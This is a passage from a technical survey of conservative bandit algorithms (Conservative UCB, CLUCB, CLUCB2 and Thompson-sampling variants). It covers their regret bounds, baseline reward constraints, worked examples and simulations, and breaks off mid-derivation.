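Conservative UCB is close to the best possible in the worst case. Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound for normally distributed rewards with variance 1. They fix μ₀, α and n, and consider any algorithm whose expected total reward after n rounds is at least (1 − α)μ₀n, whatever the means of the K new arms. The default arm's mean must not be too close to 0 or 1: both μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ must be at least √(K/n) times the larger of 1/(2√α) and √(e + 1/2), which is about 1.8. With four new arms, α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, this means at least 0.036. Under these conditions, there are means for which the algorithm's expected regret is at least the larger of

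K/((16e + 8)·αμ₀) and √(Kn)/√(16e + 8),

where 16e + 8 is about 51.5. Up to constants and the factor L, these are the two terms of Conservative UCB's regret bound.

The proof chooses means for which the necessary experiments would lose more than the constraint allows. Take μ₀ = 0.5, four new arms, 10,000 rounds and a strict α of 0.001. The learner may then lose 5 in total against the default arm. Suppose that all four new arms have mean 0.3. A learner that would also have low regret if any one of them had mean 0.7 instead must play each arm more than 6.25 times on average to tell the difference. Each play of a 0.3 arm loses 0.2, so testing all four loses more than 4 × 6.25 × 0.2 = 5, which breaks the constraint. A learner that obeys the constraint must therefore have high regret in at least one of the cases. The theorem's conservative term puts that regret at 155 or more, whereas the ordinary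 term √(Kn)/√(16e + 8) is only 28. At α = 0.1, the conservative term is below 2, and the ordinary difficulty of learning dominates.

The lower bound uses the constraint only in the last round, so it also applies to a learner that may violate the constraint earlier as long as it satisfies it at the end. Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint in every round and still matches the bound up to the factor L. Enforcing the constraint only at the end therefore cannot improve the worst-case rate by more than that factor. In the hard cases, the learner is limited by the total loss that α permits over the whole run, and checking the constraint later does not increase that total.

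This is a statement about worst-case rates, and Wu and colleagues expect a real difference in practice, because a learner that must meet the constraint in every round cannot explore early. Yang and colleagues later proved a lower bound that, like their upper bound, contains the factor Δ₀/(αμ₀ + Δ₀). Their lower bound agrees with that of Wu and colleagues, since this factor is above 0.9 in the cases Wu and colleagues use to prove their conservative term.

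### Simulations and the comparison with Unbalanced MOSS

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on a default arm of mean 0.5 and four new arms, one of mean 0.6 and three of mean 0.4. They fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1 in one experiment, and fixed α at 0.1 and varied the horizon up to 100,000 rounds in another. Each data point averages about 4,000 runs. At α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's regret per round eventually came close to that of plain UCB. The version that has to learn μ₀ did only slightly worse than the version that knows it. Part of that difference remained at α = 1, where the constraint has no effect, because knowing one arm's mean helps any learner.

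Wu and colleagues also ran Lattimore's algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, which lowers each arm's upper confidence bound by that arm's regret target divided by the number of rounds, n. With their settings, at α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the target is about 143 for the default arm and 280 for each new arm, so the bounds are lowered by about 0.014 and 0.028 respectively. These reductions matter late in the run, when the algorithm has to choose between arms with similar averages. In the early rounds the confidence intervals are many times wider, so the reductions hardly restrain exploration.

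Unbalanced MOSS had very low expected regret in the simulations, but it broke the constraint in early rounds. Its guarantee covers only the expected total at the end, and it is weak at this horizon because Lattimore's theorem multiplies the regret targets by 252. The target of 143 becomes a bound of about 36,000, which is more than the default arm earns in the whole run.

The means in these simulations pose little danger at α = 0.1. A learner that plays the four new arms equally often earns 0.45 per round on average, exactly the required amount. It could still break the constraint by starting with a 0.4 arm, but it would not fall steadily further below the limit. Conservative UCB has to explore cautiously here mainly because it starts without information about the new arms' means. A harder test would include arms that earn almost nothing, for which the slow start would prevent large losses.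 In simulations over several bandit problems, Garcelon and colleagues found that plain UCB could violate the constraint by a large margin at the start. The algorithms that enforce the constraint in every round never violated it but had somewhat higher regret.

Conservative UCB still serves as a benchmark. *Prudent-Banker* (2026), which studies adversarial rewards and delayed feedback, ran it with α = 0.1, using the best arm in hindsight as the default and supplying that arm's average reward. This setup favours Conservative UCB when performance is measured against the best fixed arm, because the algorithm plays a nearly optimal arm whenever it falls back on the default.

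The extra regret from being conservative grows in proportion to K because the algorithm has to learn about each arm separately. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, K/(αμ₀) is 80 for four new pages and 20,000 for a thousand, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. A company with a thousand candidates needs a way to learn about several pages from one visit, such as assuming that rewards are linear in a page's features.

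## Linear rewards: what the assumption buys

A linear bandit describes every action by a list of d numbers, its feature vector φ, and assumes that the action's mean reward is a weighted sum of those numbers:

⟨θ*, φ⟩ = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_dφ_d.

The learner knows the features but not the weights, which form the vector θ*. The same weights apply to every action in every round, so learning about a thousand pages requires estimating only d numbers. The available actions and their features may change from round to round, so the model also covers decisions that depend on context, such as which page to show a particular visitor.

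Kazerouni and colleagues add the usual technical conditions. The vector θ* has length at most B and every feature vector has length at most D, for known constants B and D. All mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the noise is sub-Gaussian. The linearity assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because the designer chooses the features. For example, if discounts work better next to customer reviews, the designer can add the product of the two as a feature. But if no choice of weights fits the true rewards, the guarantees in this section do not hold.

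### What two features reveal about an untried page

Suppose Zonlex describes each page by two numbers, the share of its space given to discounts and the share given to reviews. The true weights are 0.4 and 0.6, so a page with only discounts earns 40 cents per visit on average, and a page with only reviews earns 60. The current page splits its space equally and earns 50.

Tests have shown that the discount page's mean, θ₁, is between 0.33 and 0.47 and the review page's mean, θ₂, is between 0.56 and 0.64. A page with one quarter discounts and three quarters reviews has mean 0.25·θ₁ + 0.75·θ₂, which must lie between 0.50 and 0.60, although no visitor has ever seen the page. The same calculation works for every other mixture.

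Years of records from the current page are much less informative. They show that 0.5·θ₁ + 0.5·θ₂ is 0.5, so the two weights add up to 1. But weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit those records exactly as well as 0.4 and 0.6, so Zonlex can't tell from them whether to add reviews or remove them. Kazerouni and colleagues note more generally that data from the baseline may give a good estimate of θ* only in a limited subspace. Zonlex would learn more if its baseline policy varied the mixture from visitor to visitor. It would also learn more from a single further test. If it found that the discount page earns 0.4, it could work out that the review page earns 0.6, because it already knows the sum of the weights.

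### The confidence ellipsoid

To use this information safely, the learner needs a set of weight vectors that almost certainly contains θ*. It starts from an estimate θ̂, which minimises the sum of squared prediction errors plus λ times the squared length of θ. The second part, called regularisation, keeps the estimate well defined when the data do not yet cover every direction. With I for the identity matrix, the solution is

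V = λI + Σ φφᵀ, θ̂ = V⁻¹ Σ φy,

where the sums run over the m observations so far and y is the observed reward. The matrix V measures how much data the learner has in each direction. The confidence set contains every θ with

√((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)) ≤ β, where β = σ·√(d·log((1 + (m + 1)D²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·B.

This set is an ellipsoid around θ̂, narrow in directions with a lot of data and wide in directions with little. For any parameter in the set, the mean reward of an action with features φ differs from the estimate ⟨θ̂, φ⟩ by at most β·w, where w = √(φᵀV⁻¹φ). So w corresponds to 1/√n for a single arm pulled n times.

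Suppose Zonlex has shown the discount page 2,499 times and the review page 9,999 times. With λ = B = D = 1, σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, β is about 3.65. The half-width is 0.073 for the discount page, 0.036 for the review page and 0.033 for the untried page that is three-quarters reviews. The untried page has the narrowest interval. Its interval is even narrower than the weighted sum of the other two, which would have a half-width of 0.046, because no point in the ellipsoid has both weights off by their maximum.

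Proving that the ellipsoid is valid takes some care, since the learner picks actions in response to earlier noise and its data points are therefore not independent. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, found a short proof. Regularisation contributes at most √λ·B to the error of θ̂, which explains the last term of β. The rest of the error comes from the noise terms η, through the vector S = η₁φ₁ + η₂φ₂ + …. Take σ = 1 and any fixed vector u, and consider

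exp(⟨u, S⟩ − ½·Σ⟨u, φ⟩²).

Under the sub-Gaussian condition, each new round multiplies this quantity by a factor whose mean is at most 1, whichever action the learner picks. Its own mean therefore never exceeds 1. Averaging over all vectors u with suitable Gaussian weights turns it into

√(det(λI)/det(V))·exp(½·SᵀV⁻¹S),

where det is the determinant, and the mean is still at most 1. A non-negative quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, which limits the size of S. The argument also works for a round that depends on the data, such as the first round in which the limit fails. The probability that it ever fails is therefore at most δ, and the learner need not divide δ among the rounds. The determinant of V grows at most like m^d, which is where the d·log m in β² comes from.

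The proof requires that the noise have mean zero given the past. Revenue that stays high for a whole holiday week breaks this condition, because one day's error then predicts the next. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) constructs wider ellipsoids for such dependent noise.

### How CLUCB chooses an action

Kazerouni and colleagues use this ellipsoid to build an algorithm called conservative linear UCB (CLUCB). It assumes that the mean rewards of the baseline policy's actions are known. In each round, CLUCB does the following:

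1. It finds the action with the highest upper end, ⟨θ̂, φ⟩ + β·w, and takes it as the candidate. In the first round, before any data exist, the confidence set is the ball of all θ with length at most B.
2. It adds up the feature vectors of all exploratory actions so far, including the candidate, to get one vector x. It then finds the lowest value of ⟨θ, x⟩ over the confidence set.
3. It adds the known rewards from the earlier fallback rounds. If the result is at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total up to and including the current round, it plays the candidate and updates the ellipsoid.
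4. Otherwise, it plays the baseline action and leaves the ellipsoid unchanged.

Leaving the ellipsoid unchanged in fallback rounds wastes some information. Kazerouni and colleagues do this mainly to simplify the analysis.

In step 2, a single θ has to account for all the exploratory rewards. With the visits above, the estimated total for the two pages is about 7,000 dollars, and the worst θ in the ellipsoid lowers it by about 408 dollars. Adding up a separate lower confidence bound for each page, as Conservative UCB does, would lower it by about 547 dollars. The learner therefore has a larger budget for experiments after the same visits.

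At the start, however, CLUCB is more cautious than Conservative UCB. The ball contains weights that would give the review page a mean reward of −1, so with α = 0.1 the first experiment has to wait for 29 baseline rounds instead of 9. The model rules out negative mean rewards, so excluding these weights would remove the extra wait.

### Why the fallback rounds come to an end

Let r_l be the lowest mean reward of the baseline policy in any round. Let Δ_l and Δ_h be the smallest and largest gaps between the best action and the baseline action. Kazerouni and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, CLUCB satisfies the baseline constraint in every round and has regret of at most order

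d·log(DT/(λδ))·√T + n_T·Δ_h,

where n_T is the number of fallback rounds. The first term is the regret of linear UCB without a constraint. The work lies in showing that n_T stays below a limit that does not depend on T.

As with Conservative UCB, the proof is based on the last fallback round. Suppose n fallback rounds and m exploratory rounds came before it. The safety test failed in that round, so the baseline's budget, α times its total reward, was too small to cover the possible shortfall of the exploratory actions. This budget is at least αr_l·(n + m + 1).

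The upper end of each exploratory action's confidence interval was at least the best action's mean reward, which was at least Δ_l above the baseline's. The exploratory action's mean reward therefore fell short of the baseline's by at most the width of that interval minus Δ_l. The safety test uses the worst-case θ, which adds more uncertainty of the same kind.

So the question is how large the total uncertainty can be. Each exploratory round multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + w². As the determinant grows at most like m^d, the squares of the w's add up to at most order d·log m, a result that Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace back to work by Lai and others around 1980. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the w's themselves then add up to at most order √(d·m·log m). Multiplying by β gives total uncertainty of order d·√m·log m. With the constants, the proof arrives at

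αr_l·n ≤ 8d(B√λ + σ)·√(m + 1)·log(2(m + 1)/δ) − (Δ_l + αr_l)·(m + 1).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty. The second is the margin that the learner gains by exploring, and it grows in proportion to m. To see the effect, drop the constants from the first term, leaving √m·log m, and use α = 0.1 and the current page's 50 cents against the best page's 60. The margin is then 0.15 per exploratory round:

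| Exploratory rounds m | Uncertainty √m·log m | Margin 0.15·m | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 15 | 31 |
| 1,000 | 218 | 150 | 68 |
| 10,000 | 921 | 1,500 | −579 |

The difference peaks at about 69, when m is around 850. Dividing this peak by αr_l, which is 0.05, gives a maximum of about 1,400 fallback rounds. After roughly 2,800 exploratory rounds, the difference is negative and the learner never falls back again.

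With all constants included, the result is

n_T ≤ 1 + 114·d²(B√λ + σ)²/(αr_l·(Δ_l + αr_l)) · [log(62d(B√λ + σ)/(√δ·(Δ_l + αr_l)))]².

This is the form in the conference version, which requires λ to be at least 1 and at least D². In the preprint, Kazerouni and colleagues state the theorem without the factor αr_l in the denominator, although their proof yields it. The omission matters for a strict constraint. When Δ_l is well above αr_l, halving α about doubles the bound on the number of fallback rounds, but without the factor the bound would hardly increase.

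The linear bound does not depend on the number of actions. For a thousand separate pages, Yang and colleagues' bound on the extra regret from conservatism is about 13,300, ignoring constants and logarithms. For a thousand mixtures of discounts and reviews, the corresponding bound is 53. The ordinary regret also falls, from order √(KT) to order d√T, or from about 31,600 to 2,000 after a million rounds. These reductions depend on having few features. If every page had its own feature, d would equal K and the linear bounds would be worse than those that don't assume linear rewards.

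The bound is of little use for predicting a real trial. In the two-feature example with λ = B = D = 1, σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, it permits about 12 million fallback rounds. The bound is also weaker when the best action depends on the visitor, because the baseline is probably the best choice for some visitors, which makes Δ_l zero and leaves (αr_l)² in the denominator.

Kazerouni and colleagues stress that their bound on the loss from being conservative does not grow over time, while that of Wu and colleagues does. Much of this difference comes from the analysis. Conservative UCB's intervals also depend only on how often the learner has played each arm, but the published proof replaces that number with the length of the run.

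### When the baseline's rewards are unknown

A company may not know what its current policy earns from each kind of visitor. For this case, Kazerouni and colleagues give a variant that they call CLUCB2. (Garcelon and colleagues later used the same name for a different algorithm, and from here on CLUCB2 means theirs.)

A fallback round adds α times the baseline's reward to the budget, even if the learner does not know that reward. The constraint therefore becomes

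exploratory rewards + α·(rewards in fallback rounds) ≥ (1 − α)·(what the baseline would have earned in the exploratory rounds),

with the current round counted as exploratory. The variant uses the lowest value of each sum on the left over the confidence set and the highest value of the sum on the right. It also needs to know r_l, because it never values a fallback round at less than r_l on average. Baseline rewards are now informative, so the variant updates its estimate in every round. It also removes from each new confidence set any weights that an earlier set had excluded, a step that the proof needs but that can make the computation harder.

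The first term of the regret bound stays the same. The regret due to conservatism is of order d²Δ_h/(αr_l)², up to logarithmic factors, so a large gap between the baseline and the best action no longer reduces the number of fallback rounds in the bound. This is because the variant compares the candidate with an upper estimate of the baseline's reward, and the candidate's upper end is at least as high as that estimate but need not exceed it by Δ_l. In the example, the factor 1/(αr_l·(Δ_l + αr_l)) is 133, and its replacement, 1/(αr_l)², is 400.

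This safety test is more pessimistic than necessary because it can use one θ for the learner's rewards and a different θ for the baseline's. If a candidate page differs from the current one only in its picture, errors in all the other weights affect both pages equally and should cancel. Moving every term to one side of the inequality and finding the single worst θ would let these errors cancel while keeping the guarantee.

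### The simulation

Kazerouni and colleagues tested CLUCB, with known baseline rewards, on 100 arms with four features each. They drew the features and θ* from a normal distribution so that every mean reward was positive, and added normal noise with standard deviation 1. The baseline was the tenth-best arm. They averaged the results over 1,000 runs of 40,000 rounds each.

At first, CLUCB played only the baseline, so its regret per round was constant and well below that of unconstrained linear UCB, which tried some very poor arms. CLUCB then began to explore, and its regret per round approached that of linear UCB, sooner for larger α. In the first 1,000 rounds, CLUCB never violated the constraint for any α that Kazerouni and colleagues tried. Linear UCB violated it in a significant share of those rounds, especially when α was small.

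The simulation shows that the fallback rounds can end far sooner than the theoretical bound. The test conditions were favourable, since the rewards were exactly linear, the noise was exactly normal and the algorithm knew the baseline's mean. But the mean rewards were not capped at 1, so the simulation went somewhat beyond the theorem's conditions.

### Thompson sampling under a baseline constraint

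CLUCB explores by judging each action by its highest plausible reward. In Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, the learner instead draws one plausible θ at random in each round and chooses the action that would be best if that θ were correct. Without constraints, this often works better in practice than UCB. *Thompson Sampling for Constrained Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) therefore adds a baseline constraint to Thompson sampling, again for linear rewards and a baseline with known mean rewards.

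Their algorithm draws θ from a normal distribution with mean θ̂ and covariance v²V⁻¹, where v = √(9d·log(t/δ)) and λ = 1. (The printed pseudocode has V in place of V⁻¹, which would make the draws vary most in the directions with the most data, but the proofs use V⁻¹.) A random draw may greatly overstate an action's reward, so the safety test subtracts a margin proportional to w for each earlier exploratory action. The algorithm fixes the value and margin of each of these actions when the learner plays it, whereas CLUCB revalues all past actions whenever new data arrive.

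The printed test can let the learner violate the constraint, because it subtracts no margin for the candidate itself. In round 1 there are no earlier actions, so the test only compares the candidate's randomly drawn value with (1 − α) times the baseline's reward. In the two-feature example with δ = 0.01, each weight's first draw has a standard deviation of about 9. In about one run in three, the learner would therefore play the discount page in round 1, which earns 0.40 when the constraint requires 0.45. Subtracting a margin for the candidate as well fixes this without changing the rate of the regret bound.

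With K actions in each round, that bound is of order

d√T·min{√d, √log K} + d²·min{d, log K}·log² T·Δ_h/(αr_l·(αr_l + Δ_l)),

leaving out further logarithmic factors. The published theorem divides the second term by αr_l·(αr_l + Δ_l) twice, but the lemma behind it supports only the form given here. Compared with CLUCB, both terms are worse. Deb and colleagues explain that the extra √d in the first term already occurs in the analysis of Thompson sampling without a constraint. The log² T appears because the safety margin grows with time. They report no experiments, so it remains open whether the practical advantage of Thompson sampling survives when a safety test can veto its choices.

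### Several tasks with a shared structure

Even with linear rewards, learning is slow if d is large. A company that runs related experiments in many countries may learn faster by pooling them. Lin and Moothedath (2026), in *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits*, assume that each task j of M has weights θ_j = U·w_j, where all tasks share the matrix U, which has d rows and only r columns. For 100 tasks with 100 features and r = 2, this reduces the number of unknowns from 10,000 to 400. Their constraint is the stricter kind, which every action must satisfy.

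In the first phase, which lasts about √T rounds, the learner plays (1 − ρ) times the baseline's feature vector plus ρ times a random one. With α = 0.1, a baseline reward of 0.5 and random actions that might earn as little as −2, ρ can be at most 0.02. This works only if the learner can adjust actions by such small amounts. The learner then alternates between estimating U with a gradient step and estimating the w_j by solving a least-squares problem for each task. In the later phases, it always plays the action that looks best under the latest estimate. It does not check that this action is safe, so the guarantee depends on the estimate being accurate enough by then.

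The analysis assumes that the features of the actions follow a standard normal distribution. Lin and Moothedath acknowledge that this is restrictive after the first phase, when the learner selects actions for their high estimated reward. The assumption is also a problem in the first phase, because the limit on ρ makes sense only when the baseline's reward is positive. If the baseline's features have mean zero, its reward also has mean zero and is negative in about half of all rounds.

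The regret bound over all tasks is of order s·√(rMT), where s is the largest singular value of the matrix of all the weight vectors. Lin and Moothedath treat s as a constant and conclude that regret grows more slowly than the number of tasks, M. But they also assume that every task's weight vector has at least some minimum length, which forces s to grow at least as fast as √(M/r). The bound is then of order M√T, which is proportional to the number of tasks but would still be better than the d·M√T for learning each task separately.

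The √T is also doubtful. Losses against the best action are never negative, so they cannot cancel, but the proof adds them up as if they were normal noise with mean zero, which largely cancels over many rounds.

The experiments are more encouraging. In simulations with 100 tasks, 100 features, r = 2 and ten actions per task, the algorithm never violated the constraint. Two methods that also exploit the shared structure but ignore the constraint had lower regret but violated the constraint many times. A safe version of Thompson sampling that learned each task separately never violated it but had higher regret. The new algorithm also never violated the constraint on data from MovieLens, a collection of film ratings.

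Both experiments were easy in that the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.001. In the MovieLens experiment, all tasks also had identical weights, and the rewards came from a linear model that Lin and Moothedath had fitted to the ratings, not from the ratings themselves.

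## Judging past performance from noisy rewards

Conservative UCB plays the default arm far more often than the baseline constraint requires. Garcelon and colleagues showed this with a version of the algorithm whose safety test uses the true mean rewards, which a learner wouldn't know in practice. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, this version had almost the same regret as plain UCB, so the constraint itself added very little regret. Ordinary Conservative UCB had much higher regret, mostly because its safety test underestimates what the learner has already earned.

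Garcelon and colleagues propose CLUCB2, which changes CLUCB in two ways. It estimates past performance directly from the rewards received, and it considers every action that passes the safety test, not only the one with the highest upper confidence bound. Like CLUCB, it needs the baseline's mean rewards as input.

### Adding up the rewards received

CLUCB values its past exploratory actions at the worst θ in the confidence ellipsoid. If x is the sum of their feature vectors, this pessimistic total is

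⟨θ̂, x⟩ − β·√(xᵀV⁻¹x).

Ignoring logarithms, β is of order σ√d. After m exploratory rounds the square root is at most √m, so the margin CLUCB subtracts can be of order σ√(dm).

Such a large margin is often unnecessary. The ellipsoid limits the error for all combinations of features at once, so β grows with d. But the safety test needs only the total mean reward of the actions already played, and the sum of the rewards received measures this directly.

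The measurement error is the sum of the noise terms, η₁ + … + η_m. These terms form a martingale difference sequence, meaning that each averages zero given everything that happened before it. The learner's choices depend on earlier noise, but they cannot push the next noise term up or down on average. Positive and negative terms therefore largely cancel, and their sum grows only like σ√m.

CLUCB2 limits this sum with Freedman's inequality, a result from 1975 about martingales. It adds up the rewards received and subtracts

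ψ = σ√(2mL) + (2/3)·L, where L = log(3m²/δ).

For d = 25 features, m = 10,000 exploratory rounds and σ = 0.5, the leading terms of the two margins, without logarithms and constants, are

σ√(dm) = 0.5·√250,000 = 250 for CLUCB and σ√m = 0.5·√10,000 = 50 for CLUCB2.

If each default round adds 0.05 to the budget, it takes 5,000 default rounds to cover the first margin and 1,000 to cover the second.

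Logarithms and constants reduce the advantage. With δ = 0.01 and λ = B = D = 1, the full margins are up to 1,029 for CLUCB and 363 for CLUCB2. In Zonlex's example with two features and 12,498 visits, both margins are about 408 dollars, so CLUCB2 has no advantage there. Garcelon and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove their test is less pessimistic in every case. For K separate arms, adding up a lower end for each arm gives a margin of up to order σ√(Km), so the advantage of the direct sum grows with the number of arms.

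Freedman's original inequality requires bounded differences, but sub-Gaussian noise can occasionally be very large. *Constructive l2-Discrepancy Minimization with Additive Deviations* (2025) generalises the inequality slightly to cover sub-Gaussian differences. If σ is known, the first term of ψ is enough, by an argument like the one that proves the ellipsoid valid.

The unnecessary second term delays the first experiment. It equals 3.8 before any exploration when δ = 0.01. With a default arm of mean 0.5 and α = 0.1, the test as printed requires 86 default rounds before the first experiment, compared with nine for Conservative UCB. The number returns to nine if past exploration is never valued below zero, as in a later variant by Garcelon and colleagues.

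### Why the next action still needs a model

The learner has not yet received a reward for the action it is about to choose, and it may never have tried that action before. CLUCB2 therefore takes the action's lower end from the ellipsoid, raising it to 0 if it is negative. An action passes the safety test if

The baseline rewards in fallback rounds, plus the rewards received in exploratory rounds, minus ψ, plus the lower end of the action, is at least (1 − α) times the baseline's total, including this round.

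The uncertainty about θ* now affects the value of one action instead of m + 1. This also limits the harm if rewards are not linear. In CLUCB, a wrong model can overstate the reward of every past experiment, so the violation can grow with time, whereas in CLUCB2 it can overstate only the reward of the action under test. Suppose mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, the learner also caps the lower end at 1, and the noise stays within ψ. Then the budget never falls below −1, however wrong the linear model is, because the next test uses the reward received instead of the model's prediction. A wrong model can still cause high regret by leading the learner to choose poor actions.

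Like the ellipsoid, the test depends on the noise having mean zero given the past. For example, when this assumption fails in a holiday week, the learner may mistake the seasonal gain for good performance. The test also needs the margin ψ because the constraint is on mean rewards. Du and colleagues omit the margin because their constraint is on the total reward received.

### Choosing among all safe actions

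CLUCB tests one candidate per round, while CLUCB2 tests every action and plays the one with the highest upper end among those that pass. CLUCB2 plays the baseline only if no action passes or if the baseline's known mean is higher than the upper end of every passing action.

For example, take a default arm of mean 0.5, α = 0.1 and a budget that the learner estimates at 0.10 after past rounds. The next round requires a reward of 0.45, so an arm passes if its lower end is at least 0.35. There are three new arms:

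| Arm | Confidence interval | Estimated budget after playing it | Passes the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 to 0.90 | −0.25 | No |
| B | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.05 | Yes |
| C | 0.51 to 0.56 | 0.16 | Yes |

Conservative UCB picks arm A as its candidate, finds that A fails the safety check, and plays the default arm, from which it learns nothing. Wu and colleagues recommend a different rule in practice, which is to play the arm whose confidence interval has the highest lower end. This rule selects arm C. If the intervals are valid, arm C is better than the default, but its mean reward is at most 0.56. CLUCB2 plays arm B, which the learner still knows little about and whose mean reward could be as high as 0.75.

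Wu and colleagues warned that a learner that always plays the most promising safe arm might never build up a budget for the others. CLUCB2 avoids this by requiring the upper end of the arm's confidence interval to be at least the baseline's mean, which is 0.5 here. If arm B's true mean is 0.42, each play reduces the budget by 0.03 on average but also narrows the interval. The upper end eventually drops below 0.5, and the learner stops playing the arm. If the true mean is above 0.45, each play adds to the budget on average.

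Testing every action does not change the order of the computing time, because finding the upper ends already takes longer. In linear simulations by Garcelon and colleagues, with the third-best action as the baseline, CLUCB2 played neither the action with the highest upper end nor the baseline in 38.7% of the first 5,000 rounds. CLUCB would have to play the baseline in such rounds.

### Why the worst-case rate does not improve

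Garcelon and colleagues prove that, with high probability, CLUCB2 satisfies the baseline constraint in every round and has regret of at most order

σd·√T + Δ_h·d²·(B√λ + σ)²/(αr_l)²,

up to logarithmic factors. As before, r_l is the baseline's lowest mean reward and Δ_h its largest gap to the best action. (They state a failure probability of δ, but the ellipsoid and the noise bound can each fail with a probability of about δ. Using δ/2 for each would roughly correct this.)

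The second term, the regret due to conservatism, is no better than in Kazerouni and colleagues' bound for CLUCB. It is worse if the baseline is always well below the best action, because CLUCB's bound has αr_l·(αr_l + Δ_l) in the denominator, where Δ_l is the smallest gap between the baseline and the best action. CLUCB explores only actions that look at least as good as the best action, while CLUCB2 also plays actions that only look better than the baseline. When Δ_l is zero, the new analysis lowers the constant in the bound on fallback rounds from 114 to 48.

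The factor d² comes from the real losses that exploration may cause. While the learner is estimating d weights, its actions may earn less than the baseline's by a total of order σd√m, and the fallback rounds have to make up for this loss however accurately the learner measures it. For d = 25, m = 10,000 and σ = 0.5, σd√m is 1,250, compared with measurement margins of 250 and 50. Garcelon and colleagues instead attribute the unchanged dependence on d to the lower bound on the next action's reward, which still comes from the ellipsoid, but their proof drops that term.

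No other safety test can improve the worst-case rate either. For linear rewards and a baseline with mean μ₀ and gap Δ₀, Yang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the safety constraint adds regret of order d²Δ₀/(αμ₀·(αμ₀ + Δ₀)) for any algorithm. CLUCB already matches this rate up to logarithmic factors. When exploration causes smaller losses, however, the margin allowed for measurement error can account for much of the caution.

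### How much regret the changes save in experiments

Garcelon and colleagues first tested the two changes on ten separate arms with rewards of 0 or 1. They drew the means at random between 0.25 and 0.75, used the fourth-best arm as the default and set α to 0.05. They generated 70 such problems, ran 40 simulations of each and reported the problem in which the new algorithm had the smallest advantage over Conservative UCB. In that problem, adding up the received rewards reduced regret by 43%, the new choice rule by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%. Playing the safe arm with the highest lower end helped much less than the new choice rule.

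The linear experiment used 30 actions with 100 features each and the sixth-best action as the baseline. The reported problem was again the least favourable of 70. CLUCB2's regret was 38% lower than CLUCB's on that problem, but this time nearly all of the gain came from the choice rule. The new way of measuring past rewards made little difference there, although it helped on average over the 70 problems.

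With the new choice rule, the learner did slightly better than a version of CLUCB that evaluates the constraint exactly. That version still plays the baseline whenever its only candidate fails the constraint, so some of its baseline plays come from the choice rule rather than from poor estimates.

Garcelon and colleagues based one test on real data from Jester, a collection of joke ratings. They took 40 jokes that 19,181 users had all rated and described each joke by 35 features fitted to the ratings. The learner had to learn which jokes a new user liked, with the tenth-best joke as the baseline and α = 0.01. Averaged over 100 users, CLUCB2 had less than half the regret of CLUCB over 100,000 rounds. But the rewards came from the fitted linear model with normal noise added, so the experiment does not show how CLUCB2 performs when real preferences depart from that model.

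### Checking the constraint only at fixed dates

A manager may review results once a week instead of after every visit, so Garcelon and colleagues also study a constraint that applies only every g rounds. Their variant, CLUCB2T, tests whether the learner could still meet the constraint at the next check by playing the baseline until then. Each of those baseline rounds would add at least αr_l to the budget, so the test counts these gains in advance.

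With a default arm of mean 0.5, α = 0.1 and a check every 1,000 rounds, the learner can start exploring immediately. Even if its first 100 actions earn nothing and leave it 45 short of the required reward, it can make up the shortfall by playing the default arm for the remaining 900 rounds. In general, a learner with a single default arm can explore freely for the first αg rounds.

Lengthening the gap g between checks improves the regret bound only once g exceeds a threshold of order d²/(α³μ₀²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Above that threshold, the extra regret from being conservative in the bound falls as g grows and eventually reaches zero. With all constants included, the threshold for Zonlex's two-feature example is about 1.5 billion visits.

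This is compatible with Wu and colleagues' lower bound, which holds even if the constraint applies only at the end. In a run that long, the ordinary regret of learning already exceeds their conservative term.

The benefit appears much sooner in experiments. In runs of 20,000 rounds with separate arms, the extra regret compared with plain UCB fell as the checks became less frequent. Some extra regret remained even with a single check at the end, because the safety test used pessimistic estimates and still rejected some arms. On the Jester data, with checks every 10,000 or 12,000 rounds, regret came closer to that of unconstrained linear UCB. The learner's budget was negative for part of the initial phase. The relaxed constraint permits this, but a company short of cash might not survive it.

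The checks can be unevenly spaced. If the learner knows the shortest possible gap between checks, it can plan for that gap every time. If the gaps are random with a known distribution, it can plan for a gap that is almost certainly shorter than the real one. But if an auditor may arrive at any time without warning, the learner has to satisfy the constraint in every round.

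## Guaranteeing the rewards received, not only their expectation

The baseline constraint has so far covered only the mean rewards of the pages that visitors saw. An auditor sees the revenue that came in, which can differ from those means. A company that owes a fixed payment, or a fund that has promised its clients a return, needs a guarantee on the money it actually receives.

The constraint on means is the expected-reward constraint. The received-reward constraint puts the rewards actually obtained, noise included, in place of the means.

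Suppose the default arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and α = 0.1. A learner plays it nine times and then plays a new arm three times. After these 12 rounds, the constraint requires a total reward of at least 5.4. If the new arm has mean 0.1 but happens to give 1, 0 and 0, the learner has received 5.5, while the mean rewards add up to only 4.8. The received-reward constraint holds and the expected-reward constraint fails. If the new arm has mean 0.6 but gives 0 all three times, the learner has received only 4.5, while the mean rewards add up to 6.3. Now the expected-reward constraint holds and the received-reward constraint fails, so neither constraint implies the other. But a learner that satisfies the received-reward constraint in every possible run also satisfies the weaker constraint that must hold only on average over runs, because the noise averages out.

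### When even the baseline falls short

Now let the default arm be noisy, with mean μ₀ = 0.5 and σ = 0.5. A page that earns either a dollar or nothing from each visitor, with equal probability, fits this description. If the company shows only this page for t rounds, the total it receives falls short of 0.5·t by more than σ√(2t·log(1/δ)) with probability at most δ. The constraint permits a shortfall of αμ₀t. The permitted shortfall covers the noise once

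αμ₀t ≥ σ√(2t·log(1/δ)), that is, t ≥ 2σ²·log(1/δ)/(αμ₀)².

For α = 0.1 and 95% confidence, this gives t ≥ 599:

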